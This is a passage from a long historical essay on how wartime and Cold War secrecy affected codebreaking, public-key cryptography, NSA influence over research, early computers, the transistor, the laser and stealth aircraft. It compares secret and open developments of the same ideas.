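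The books are only one possible explanation. The United States spent more than $2 billion developing and producing radar during the war, and Brittain (1985) traces the postwar momentum in microwave technology to that effort. The mass release of secret patent applications, many of them for radar inventions, came a month before the laboratory closed, and at about the same time engineers changed jobs and surplus equipment became available. *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* (Gross and Roche, 2024) examines more broadly how programs like this one give rise to industries. To isolate the effect of publication, a researcher would need to compare techniques explained in the books with similar ones that stayed classified, or firms that had hired former staff with firms that had only the books.

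The second comparison would be especially useful. The laboratory had recruited from 69 universities, and those scientists took home much of what they knew. If the results resembled those for wartime patents, where secrecy hurt outsiders most, the volumes would have most helped engineers who had never worked on the program.

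## Codebreaking and cryptography: the same discoveries made in secret and in the open

Codebreaking is the strongest case for secrecy because an enemy who learns that a cipher is broken can shut the codebreakers out by replacing it. The Germans needed months to adapt when the Allies dropped radar-blinding foil, but they could have replaced a cipher much faster if they had known it was broken. Secret agencies and open researchers also made the same discoveries separately in this field, so historians can compare what each group did with them.

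### Guarding Ultra

Ultra was the code name for intelligence that the Allies got by reading German radio messages, most of them enciphered on the Enigma machine. The British often passed it to commanders as the work of "Boniface", an imaginary agent in German headquarters. Commanders could act on it only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could explain how they knew, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*.

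These rules took time and effort to follow. When Ultra revealed a mass of German vehicles in woods near Marburg, American air commanders sent a pilot over the area and attacked only after he had reported the vehicles. In March 1945 a message revealed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the western front. The Americans destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover. Army headquarters also had to receive Ultra in a very secure hand cipher, which handled at most a third as much traffic as a machine. The rule dated from North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun a headquarters, and by 1945 some American officers thought it was no longer worth the delay.

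The U-boat war gives some idea of what the Allies stood to lose if the Germans learned of Ultra. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives figures for 1941, when Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center, began reading the U-boats' messages and the navy steered convoys around them. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month from March through June to 120,000 in the second half of the year. Germany also moved a third of its U-boats to the Mediterranean in those months, so evasion doesn't explain the whole drop. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' Enigma, and Bletchley couldn't read it until December. Losses on the convoy routes rose steeply that autumn, then fell once Bletchley could read the messages again, even though more U-boats were at sea. If the Germans had known about Ultra, they could have locked Bletchley out like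 this deliberately.

Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley, thought the war would have lasted at least a year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two, according to the British Academy. He admitted that such estimates are speculative and thought the Allies would have won anyway. Even if he overrated his old colleagues' work, Ultra was clearly worth a few extra reconnaissance flights.

### The reviews that kept clearing Enigma

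German intelligence bureaus investigated Enigma's security many times during the war and kept concluding that the enemy couldn't read it regularly. They blamed their losses on spies, loose talk, British radar and their own radio operators. In August 1943 the U-boat command logged a warning from an agent inside the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma, but did little in response, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a review of Ratcliff's book.

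Ratcliff blames the way the Germans organized their intelligence more than any flaw in the machine. Each service had its own cipher specialists, and they cooperated badly. One group might spend years attacking a foreign cipher that another was already reading. The services didn't coordinate their use of Enigma either, so operators sometimes sent the same message word for word under several keys. Once Bletchley had read one version, it could use the text to work out the other keys.

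The Allies set up specialist teams to attack their own side's ciphers and check their own radio traffic for mistakes. Similar teams would have helped the Germans a great deal, but the German bureaus were unwilling to ask for outside help. The Allied teams worked in secret, so a government can test a cipher without publishing it, but it must give full access to reviewers who are trying to break it.

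Besides secrecy between the services, German signals intelligence suffered from low priority and too few people, and its experts were convinced that nobody could break a machine with so many possible settings. The Allies weren't consistently better, and between 1940 and 1943 German codebreakers located up to 60% of the North Atlantic convoys. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* (2024) describes failures on both sides, each of which put far more resources into reading enemy messages than into protecting its own.

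The British kept Ultra secret until 1974, and the secrecy also covered their Colossus computer. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, still insisted that Enigma had been secure. He argued, in part, that the Allies would never have kept such a triumph to themselves.

### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1978

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and the recipient need to share a secret key before they can communicate. In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to manage huge numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the communications security arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that there was no alternative to sharing secret keys in advance.

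Ellis changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report, as he recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. The report's unknown author proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker. The recipient had made the noise and so could subtract it, but an eavesdropper could not. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could also be secure without a shared secret, although his proof used impossibly large tables of numbers.

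His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so N is 15, and the message is 7. Dividing 7<sup>15</sup> by 15 leaves 13, which the sender transmits. The recipient uses the primes to work out that the message leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 (because 13<sup>3</sup> does) and 1 when divided by 3 (because 13 does). The only number below 15 that fits is 7. An eavesdropper could do the same after splitting 15 into 3 and 5, but splitting the product of two enormous primes is much harder.

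American university researchers who knew nothing of this made the same discoveries a few years later.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages don't need a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A practical method using two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
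| Two people can agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

Ellis writes that Williamson had his idea long before he wrote it up, so the last gap was really longer. Ellis considers RSA and Cocks's scheme variants of one method, although RSA lets the recipient choose the exponent that the sender uses and Cocks always used N.

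GCHQ didn't disclose any of this until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Outsiders had to rely on GCHQ's own papers for the dates, and Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed them. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* says Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the invention in parallel.

The secret group came first every time, so this comparison does not support the claim that secrecy slowed the discovery itself. GCHQ had a pressing practical problem and the Bell report, which Schneier says the American government had promptly classified. But it lacked people to develop the idea. In December 1977, almost eight years after his proof, Ellis wrote that the agency was considering possible applications and that many colleagues were worried about impostors.

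By then the open researchers were well ahead on that problem. Diffie and Hellman had also proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that when MIT offered to mail out a report on RSA, 7,000 people asked for one. Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle soon published another public-key scheme, based on a different mathematical puzzle. Ellis says nobody in the secret community had anticipated this scheme, though it turned out to be weak.

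The harm that GCHQ's secrecy did to the public is easy to exaggerate. Ellis deliberately left specific applications out of his history, so the agency may have used the idea more than outsiders know. Civilian demand also grew slowly. Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who ran the US National Security Agency (NSA) from 1977, recalled that few people outside governments wanted encryption even once good systems were available. If GCHQ had published in 1973, businesses might not have used the method much sooner. But researchers would have had three more years to test and improve it before internet users needed it, and by 2014 RSA was protecting most encrypted internet traffic.

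### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 to 1990

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses used widely. By 1974 its designers knew about a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted versions. If some differences between them turn up more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

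IBM built DES to resist the attack but agreed with the NSA to keep it secret, because it would work against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage by publishing it. Eli Biham, an Israeli cryptographer, and Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, did not reveal until 1994 that the company had known about it all along.

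This head start of about sixteen years was much longer than GCHQ's and probably more useful. GCHQ had found a way to protect messages, which becomes more valuable as more people use it, whereas IBM and the NSA had found a way to read other people's messages, which stops working once designers know to defend against it. No public evidence shows how often the NSA used the technique, if at all, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

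Secrecy had a mixed effect on defense. People who used DES were protected against differential cryptanalysis without knowing why. Even Biham and Shamir's best attack on DES needed about 140 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical. But designers who didn't know about the technique could leave their ciphers open to it. FEAL, which Japan's telephone company published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it. An American firm designing its own cipher in the 1980s could have made the same mistake, and the NSA could not have explained the problem without revealing the attack.

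In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that worked better against DES than differential cryptanalysis did. As with Merkle and Hellman's puzzle, the larger open community found an idea that the smaller secret one had apparently missed.

Outsiders distrusted DES from the start because nobody would explain its design. They were right about the key, the secret number an attacker has to guess. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys to try, so the compromise made guessing 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption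 Standard* publicly summarized an investigation that stayed classified. The process that made DES weaker against guessing, which everybody understood, also made it stronger against an attack the public didn't know about. Without an explanation, critics had no good way to tell the sensible design choices from the harmful one.

### The NSA and the universities, 1977 to 1981

According to an internal history, the NSA regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had found it without using secret material. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, whom reporters later identified as an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to host a conference on similar work. He warned that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws.

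Hellman had already asked the agency which subjects he should avoid, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publishing was legal, but he advised Hellman's students not to give their own talks, because the university would find it harder to pay their legal bills. In October 1977 two of them stood on stage while Hellman presented their work, and nobody prosecuted them.

The government did have one power it could use immediately, which was to put secrecy orders on inventions. In 1978 the patent office put one on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The university protested, and the patent office lifted the order within months. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) covers the incident. Secrecy orders had worked on wartime contractors without attracting attention,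 but a professor with sympathetic press coverage was much harder to silence.

Inman asked an internal panel for options, and it offered three: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, but the NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival" in Congress. In 1979 he appealed to the public, warning that unrestrained discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to read foreign communications and protect its own.

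A study group of the American Council on Education then proposed that researchers and journals voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Advisers to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, called the proposal a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*. Voluntary review began anyway and lasted about a decade. Inman said it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

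The NSA also had a less visible influence through research funding. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, and approved the one that funded Rivest's work on RSA because the wording was too general for reviewers to see the threat. When Adleman applied in 1979, the NSA offered to fund him itself. He refused because he feared his work would be classified, and eventually got his grant from the foundation. Outsiders can't tell how many less famous researchers changed their plans, because agencies often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal.

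Inman later said the harm to intelligence had been smaller than he feared, since foreign governments and companies were slow to encrypt their messages. This is fairly good evidence, because he was admitting his own warnings had been too pessimistic. He also said that if he could do it again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter's design as an example of the damage weak civilian security can do.

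Hellman still thought he had been right about the need for public cryptography, but he regretted listening to his ego in the dispute instead of trying to understand both sides.

### The unexplained curve seeds

In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that many systems use for digital signatures. A standard procedure generated each curve from an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. The NSA had supplied the seeds and never said where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew how to exploit.

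This worry was reasonable, because the NSA did put a backdoor, a hidden way in, into a different standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The usual explanation for the seeds was innocent. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, was said to have made them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", then forgotten the exact words.

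In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic solved the puzzle with the company's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) shows that whoever made the seeds used the time on the computer's clock to start an ordinary random number generator, then tried its outputs until one produced a valid curve. The seed for P-256 came from a run that started at 01:52:34 (Greenwich time) on August 16, 1997. Valsorda (2026) reproduced the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. About half of the valid seeds it generates don't appear in the standard, and nobody has explained why.

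That gap is too small to hide a backdoor of the kind people feared. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable curves from that run, it would have had only about a billion choices. The most worrying proposal, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, assumed about a trillion times as many.

Most specialists had trusted the curves, so the suspicion did limited practical harm. But Valsorda thinks it damaged public confidence in sound systems, which is partly why he offered a reward for the answer. The NSA could have published the explanation in 2000 without helping an enemy. By the time people went looking for it, Solinas had forgotten or misremembered the method, and a search for archives had found nothing. The NSA could also have left much less room for suspicion by deriving the seeds from the digits of pi, as a group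 of cryptographers called Brainpool did for its own curves in 2005.

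## Early computers, transistors and lasers: released and withheld results compared

The US Army showed its new electronic computer, ENIAC, to the press within a year of the German surrender. Britain had more electronic computers, the Colossus machines, but it took most of them apart and kept them all secret. American officers later considered classifying the transistor and decided not to, and the Pentagon classified one of several projects to build a laser. In each case, historians can ask what happened to the released and withheld results.

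### Colossus and other secret machines

The British built Colossus to attack the Lorenz cipher, which protected teleprinter messages between German army headquarters. A Lorenz machine enciphered messages with twelve wheels, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work out each wheel's starting position. For the first two wheels alone, they had to go through the message 1,271 times and count matches each time, which was simple but far too slow to do by hand.

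Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, led the team that built Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine. Haigh and Priestley (2020), in *Contextualizing Colossus*, date its arrival at Bletchley to January 18, 1944. By March it was handling about 15 messages a day, while each of the earlier machines handled one. The Post Office had built ten Colossus machines by the end of the war.

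Haigh and Priestley credit the engineers' experience with telephone equipment, which had to run unattended, and their close contact with the codebreakers. Secrecy had mixed effects on the work. According to Randell's *The COLOSSUS* (1980), Flowers's team couldn't use the station's drawing office at first, so they drew circuit diagrams freehand. But they had priority for supplies and didn't have to account for anything. As with the Manhattan Project, it is hard to tell whether these privileges came from secrecy or from high-level backing. Churchill's chief military adviser had written to the Post Office in support of the work.

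Restricting secrets to people with specific clearances wasted some effort. As war approached, Flowers was helping with a device that aimed anti-aircraft guns by sound. He had clearance for radar and knew that it would probably make the device obsolete before he and his colleagues could finish it, but he wasn't allowed to tell them.

Secrecy between allies wasted more money. While the British were refusing to share their methods for attacking Enigma, Bell Laboratories designed its own million-dollar machine for the task, codenamed Madame X, which accomplished little. After Britain and the United States agreed to share Enigma secrets, National Cash Register built 121 successful machines, delivering the first in mid-1943.

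Some American codebreaking machines failed without outsiders hearing of them. The US Army abandoned one, the Freak, after two years because its counters and memory never worked reliably. In 1980 Randell wrote that no American codebreaking machine from the same period as Colossus had matched it in size or complexity. Using records released since then, Haigh and Priestley describe several comparable projects, most of which failed or arrived too late.

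### The EDVAC report and the Moore School lectures

ENIAC, which was meant to calculate artillery tables, also began as a secret project. The Army spent $486,804.22 on it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering (Moye 1996, *ENIAC*). The first full report on the machine, in November 1945, was stamped "Restricted" and had a print run of 91 copies (History of Information, *Key Events in the Development of the First General Purpose Electronic Digital*). The Army unveiled ENIAC on February 14, 1946.

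Operators had to set up each new problem on ENIAC by hand, with switches and cables. Its inventors, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, planned a successor, EDVAC, that would keep its instructions in the same electronic memory as its data. Changing the program would be as easy as changing the numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann got clearance to join their discussions in September 1944 and wrote up the design in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*.

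In June 1945 Herman Goldstine, the Army's officer on the project and its security officer, gave copies of von Neumann's report on a stored-program computer to 24 people connected with the project. Mauchly (1979), in *Amending the ENIAC Story*, complained that Goldstine also sent it to outsiders, some of them abroad, without telling the inventors. Von Neumann had described the machine in terms of imaginary neurons instead of vacuum tubes because he wanted to avoid classification, according to History of Information's *Von Neumann Privately Circulates the First Theoretical Description of a Stored-Program Computer*.

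Eckert and Mauchly's own reports were still classified, so von Neumann got most of the credit. Mauchly insisted that von Neumann had only rephrased their ideas. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he named a colleague, Harry Huskey, who remembered hearing the plan for a shared memory months before von Neumann arrived. Eckert and Mauchly also lost their patent on EDVAC. A court later ruled that circulating the draft had amounted to publication, so they had applied too late. This left other builders free to use the design.

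In July and August 1946 the Moore School held a course of 48 lectures on building computers. It invited 28 engineers and mathematicians, and others sat in. Many expected to hear about ENIAC, but several lecturers concentrated on EDVAC. Two students came from the Navy's and the Army's codebreaking organizations, so secret agencies also learned from the course. In 1950 the Navy received a secret computer called Atlas, and its builders sold a commercial version.

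The table traces five later machines. The Manchester "Baby" was a small prototype, generally considered the first computer to run a program stored in its own electronic memory.

| Machine | First working | Debt to the EDVAC report and lectures | Debt to Bletchley Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Baby | June 1948 | The stored-program principle | Max Newman, who had ordered Colossus, started the laboratory |
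| EDSAC, Cambridge | May 1949 | Maurice Wilkes read the report and attended the last two weeks of lectures | None known |
| SEAC, Washington | 1950 | The basic design | None known |
| Pilot ACE, National Physical Laboratory | 1950 | Alan Turing's proposal cited the report | Turing himself |
| MOSAIC, Post Office | 1955 | Indirect, through Turing's design | Two Colossus engineers built it |

The EDVAC report spread much further than either of the wartime machines. Moye writes that nobody ever copied ENIAC and that its circuits had little influence. But openness didn't help the team whose work Goldstine had circulated. Quarrels over credit and patents broke up the team, and EDVAC didn't run its first application until October 1951, later than four of the machines in the table. The inventors would have had less to quarrel about if they had been free to publish under their own names.

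### Did secrecy cost Britain a computer industry?

The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that if Britain had released the Colossus machines in 1945, Turing, Newman and Flowers would quickly have adapted them for science. He suggests that the internet and even the personal computer might then have arrived a decade or more earlier.

Haigh and Priestley reject this because Colossus was too specialized. It compared a message with the output of the Lorenz wheels, and the engineers had built the layout of those wheels into its circuits. Newman was about to start a computing laboratory, so he had good reason to want useful machines. Yet in June 1945 he recommended keeping only two complete Colossi and breaking up the others after saving their counters and tape readers for computing groups.

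Colossus could do a little more than this suggests. One of its users told Randell that a colleague had found a way to make it multiply, though it took too much plugging to be worthwhile. Britain's codebreaking agency also tried to adapt its two surviving machines to more general tasks, with some success. But nobody needed a Colossus to build a stored-program computer, and the EDVAC report explained the idea of stored programs, which Colossus lacked.

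The people who had worked on Colossus mattered more than the machines, and secrecy didn't stop them from using what they had learned. Newman moved to Manchester University in October 1945. Officials invited Douglas Hartree, an influential scientific supporter of early British computing, to see the Colossi expressly to win his backing for Newman's project. The Royal Society approved funding for the project in July 1946. Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory, and the head of Bletchley Park promised to support his computer there. In both cases, officials shared the secret selectively to help a civilian project.

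Britain also had radar engineers who could handle fast electronic signals. History News Network's *Secrets, spies and supercomputers* notes that many later built influential computers at universities and companies. F. C. Williams and Tom Kilburn came to Manchester from the wartime radar establishment, learned the stored-program principle from Newman and had the Baby working within 18 months. The electronics company Ferranti delivered a commercial version of the Baby's successor in February 1951, a few weeks before the US Census Bureau accepted America's first commercial computer, the UNIVAC.

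Britain therefore had an early lead in computers despite keeping Colossus secret. It may even have gained from being more secretive than the United States. In the autumn of 1945 Flowers and his colleague William Chandler toured American computing laboratories, saw ENIAC and learned about the plans for EDVAC. They couldn't mention Colossus, so the Americans learned little from them.

Secrecy did have drawbacks. Turing couldn't openly tell skeptics at the National Physical Laboratory that Flowers had made thousands of vacuum tubes run reliably. This probably mattered less after February 1946, when anyone could point to ENIAC's 18,000 tubes. Turing wanted Chandler and another Colossus engineer, Allen Coombs, to build his computer at the Post Office, but the plan fell through. The director of the Post Office's research station moved Flowers back to telephone work. The country needed telephones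 badly, so the director might have done the same if Colossus had been famous.

British companies did lose ground to American ones in the 1950s and 1960s, when American companies had a much larger home market and large military orders. The secrecy of the codebreaking machine Colossus seems unlikely to explain this decline, which began after British engineers had built the first stored-program computer. Randell, who did more than anyone to make Colossus public, thought the machine was an important source of the vitality of British computing after the war.

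The clearest loss was probably to science and the historical record. At Bletchley, Turing invented a statistical method that let investigators stop collecting evidence once they had enough. Abraham Wald rediscovered it in the United States, developed it further and got the credit. The British government released its first photographs of Colossus in October 1975, and its codebreaking agency was still releasing new ones in January 2024, according to Bruderer's *The Colossus*.

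### The transistor

A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current, as a vacuum tube does, but it is smaller and uses much less power. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Laboratories made the first one in December 1947. Bell kept it secret for six months while preparing its patents.

The two inventors worried that Purdue University would publish first. Purdue's physicists had been studying germanium, the material in the first transistors, since 1942. They had seen related effects without understanding them, and their work had influenced Bell's experiments (Bray 1997). Much of this research had begun as a search for better radar detectors, so the two groups had drawn on the same wartime program.

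On June 23, 1948, a week before the planned press conference, Bell's research director Ralph Bown showed the transistor to a group of military officers. He told them that the press would see the same demonstration but didn't ask for permission. As Brattain put it, "They had to take action if they wanted to stop it." Some officers wanted to keep the transistor secret until they understood what it could do, but none of the services objected, according to PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999). Bell's managers seem to have understood that officials would find it easier to refuse a request than to object without being asked. The announcement went ahead on June 30, and the *New York Times* gave it four and a half inches on page 46.

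Bell released transistor technology in stages. At a symposium in September 1951, it told about 300 people, mostly from the armed services, their contractors and universities, what transistors could do. It withheld details of how to make them, partly because the services wanted those methods protected. Western Electric, which manufactured Bell's equipment, opened the first commercial production line that October (IEEE-USA InSight). In April 1952 Bell taught about 40 companies to make transistors in a nine-day course. Each company had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties.

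Newcomers could afford the license. One licensee was Texas Instruments, then a small company that made equipment for oil exploration. In 1954 it began selling silicon transistors and supplied the germanium ones in the first commercial transistor radio. The Japanese company that became Sony also took a license and was selling its own radio by 1955. A classified program would probably have included General Electric and Bell's other large rivals, because they already did secret work, but would have been much less likely to include a Tokyo company with no military customers.

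Antitrust pressure and military spending, as well as openness, helped transistors spread. The US government had sued Bell's parent company, AT&T, for monopoly in 1949, which gave AT&T a reason to license generously. The 1956 settlement required it to license its existing patents free of charge to most American firms. The armed services also paid for some of the early production lines and bought many of the transistors. They could have spent the same money on a classified program, but they would have missed the improvements that came from companies making radios and hearing aids.

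Classifying the transistor might not have kept it secret for long. In 1948 two German physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, independently built a similar device, and the French announced it the following year. Researchers at Purdue were also close to inventing one. Secrecy would have hidden Bell's manufacturing methods for longer than the transistor's existence. Those methods were more useful to a rival, because manufacturing transistors consistently was much harder than building one.

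### Gordon Gould, TRG and the laser

In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down a design for a device he called a laser, which would produce an intense, narrow beam of light. The following year he joined TRG, a small defense contractor, which asked the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency for $300,000 to build one. The agency granted nearly $1 million in 1959 and classified the project. Gould had taken part in communist groups in the 1940s, and officials refused him a clearance. He stayed at TRG but couldn't join the team building his invention.

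On May 16, 1960, Theodore Maiman got the first laser working at Hughes Research Laboratories in California, on a budget of about $50,000. TRG had spent or been promised about twenty times as much.

The choice of material explains this result better than classification does. A laser needs a material in which more atoms are in an excited, high-energy state than in a lower one. Light of the right color then makes the excited atoms give off more of the same light. TRG put much of its effort into hot metal vapors, which were well understood but difficult to handle. Charles Townes, who had published a theory of the laser with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Laboratories in December 1958, led a group at Columbia that also chose a vapor. That group worked without TRG's restrictions, and Maiman still beat it.

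Maiman put a ruby rod inside a coiled photographic flash lamp. He knew ruby well from earlier work on masers, which amplify microwaves instead of light. Most specialists had dismissed ruby, partly because a published measurement suggested that it turned only about 1% of the light it absorbed into the glow that a laser needs. Maiman repeated the measurement and got about 75%. The mistaken figure was in the open literature, so his competitors could have checked it too, but they chose other materials.

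With a clearance, Gould might have saved TRG some time or persuaded it to take ruby more seriously. But TRG didn't get its cesium vapor laser working until 1962, so he would have had to save nearly two years to beat Maiman with that design. Dated notebooks from the project could show how often the team got stuck on questions he could have answered.

Excluding Gould hurt the project, even if it didn't decide who built the first laser. The government paid a million dollars for the project and then kept out the person who had thought of it. Frisch and Peierls could work on uranium when they were kept off radar, but Gould had no comparable project to move to.

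After Maiman announced his result, classification of the competing project did little to slow the field. Bell scientists published results from their own ruby laser that October. They had known the theory for almost two years but had lacked a good reason to try ruby.

### Closer comparisons

Bell's openness and Britain's secrecy explain only part of why the transistor spread quickly and Colossus had few descendants. Engineers could put transistors into radios, telephones and hearing aids, whereas Colossus was built to help break one cipher. Even if Bell had classified the transistor and Britain had published Colossus, the transistor would probably still have changed more industries.

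Comparisons within one field remove some of these differences. The two vapor laser projects used related techniques at the same time, one in secret and one in the open, and neither built the first laser, which is modest evidence that classification didn't decide the race. The two American machines for attacking Enigma are a better test of sharing, because they had the same target and Britain shared its methods with the builders of only one. But different companies designed them, and the designers of the second could learn from the first, so better information may not explain all of the improvement.

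The EDVAC report comes closest to a release that officials hadn't planned. Goldstine sent it abroad while related reports from the same laboratory stayed classified, and builders in two countries used the design. But he sent it because he thought it was unusually good, so the classified reports might have attracted fewer readers even if he had sent them too.

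## Stealth aircraft and special access programs

Lockheed built the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, in a special access program. It was ready for combat five years after the US Air Force ordered it. The Navy then tried to build a stealth bomber, the A-12, also in a special access program. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to rescue it in January 1991, before it had ever flown. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why one program succeeded and the other failed.

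### How an aircraft hides from radar

A radar detects an aircraft from the waves that bounce straight back. A flat panel reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so designers can tilt the panels to send most of the energy elsewhere. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes shaping the aircraft to return as few strong reflections as possible and using materials that absorb some of the remaining energy. The reduction has to be very large because a radar's range depends on the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects. Cutting the reflection to a sixteenth only halves the distance at which the radar can detect the aircraft.

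### A Soviet theory and an American computer program

To choose an aircraft's shape, engineers had to predict how it would reflect radar. A radar wave creates electric currents on the aircraft's skin, and these currents send waves back out. The standard method, physical optics, treated each patch of skin as part of an endless smooth surface, so it missed the extra currents near edges. These extra currents matter most on a stealth aircraft, because its tilted panels send the main reflection away from the radar. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev found a way to add the missing currents, as IEEE's *Physical theory of diffraction* explains.

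Ufimtsev (1962) published the theory openly in the Soviet Union in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971 and didn't classify the translation. According to the online profile *Pytor Ufimtsev*, Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, turned the theory into a computer program within months of reading it, and the Soviet Union all but ignored the work.

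In April 1976 Lockheed beat Northrop in a competition to design a stealth aircraft. The testers had to build a new pole to hold Lockheed's model because the old one reflected more radar waves than the model did. The F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *F-117 Development* credits the win partly to Lockheed's ability to predict reflections by computer, which Northrop lacked.

Publishing the book openly helped a rival. Classifying it might have delayed the American aircraft, although Lockheed could still have tested models or worked out some of the theory itself. But Soviet engineers could read the book for nine years before the Americans translated it, and they apparently made little use of it. To use the theory, an aircraft company needed someone who saw its use, a computer and a customer willing to pay. According to EBSCO, Lockheed's computers were so limited even in the 1970s that the designers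 built the aircraft out of flat triangular facets. A Soviet designer in 1962 would have had much less computing power.

The Americans left the theory public but kept their use of it secret. Northrop could therefore use Ufimtsev's approach later for its B-2 bomber without access to Lockheed's secrets. Soviet engineers could have done the same if they had realized that the theory was worth a large investment.

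### Have Blue and the F-117

Lockheed's design became Have Blue, a small demonstration aircraft. DARPA gave Lockheed a contract for it in early 1977, and the aircraft flew that December. Lockheed started work on the F-117 in November 1978, according to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*. The first F-117 flew on June 18, 1981, and the unit flying it was ready for combat on October 26, 1983. That was 31 months from the start of work to the first flight, and another 28 months until the unit was ready for combat.

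The Air Force kept the project secret so that other countries wouldn't start on countermeasures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* describes Lockheed and Air Force groups working closely together under "streamlined management" and very tight secrecy. After the Pentagon confirmed the aircraft's existence in November 1988, officers cited the program as a model for buying weapons.

Several of the program's advantages had little to do with secrecy, and an open program could have had them too. Lockheed had already flown Have Blue, which Brown, one of the F-117's designers, called "a real head start" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*. The Skunk Works, Lockheed's unit for advanced projects, also used proven parts from other aircraft where it could. Ben Rich, who ran the unit, said this made him confident enough to start production before development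 was finished. The order was also small, at 59 aircraft.

Light oversight is harder to separate from secrecy, because officials who didn't know about the aircraft couldn't ask for briefings or changes. General Nichols thought the Manhattan Project had also needed protection from such requests. However, a government can also exempt an acknowledged program from some reviews.

Secrecy also limited how the Air Force could use the aircraft once it was finished. For five years the Air Force had a combat-ready stealth unit that it didn't acknowledge. A commander without access couldn't include the F-117 in a war plan, and other crews couldn't practice working with an aircraft they had never heard of. The Air Force accepted this because exposing the F-117 would have given other countries more time to adapt their radars. As with Window, the foil that Britain held back from its bombers, the decision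 made sense only if the enemy's adaptation would have done more harm than the delay.

### The A-12

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to develop a stealth aircraft to replace the A-6, its carrier-based attack plane, and have it in service by 1994. The new aircraft, the A-12, was a special access program from the beginning. Two teams competed for the contract, and the team of General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas won it in January 1988 with a promise to fly the first aircraft in 30 months.

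That was almost exactly as long as the F-117 had taken, but the A-12's builders had no equivalent of Have Blue and too little experience with the composite materials the design required. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that they allowed nine months between design and assembly, when fourteen was normal. By the end the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight, a serious problem for a plane that has to land on a ship.

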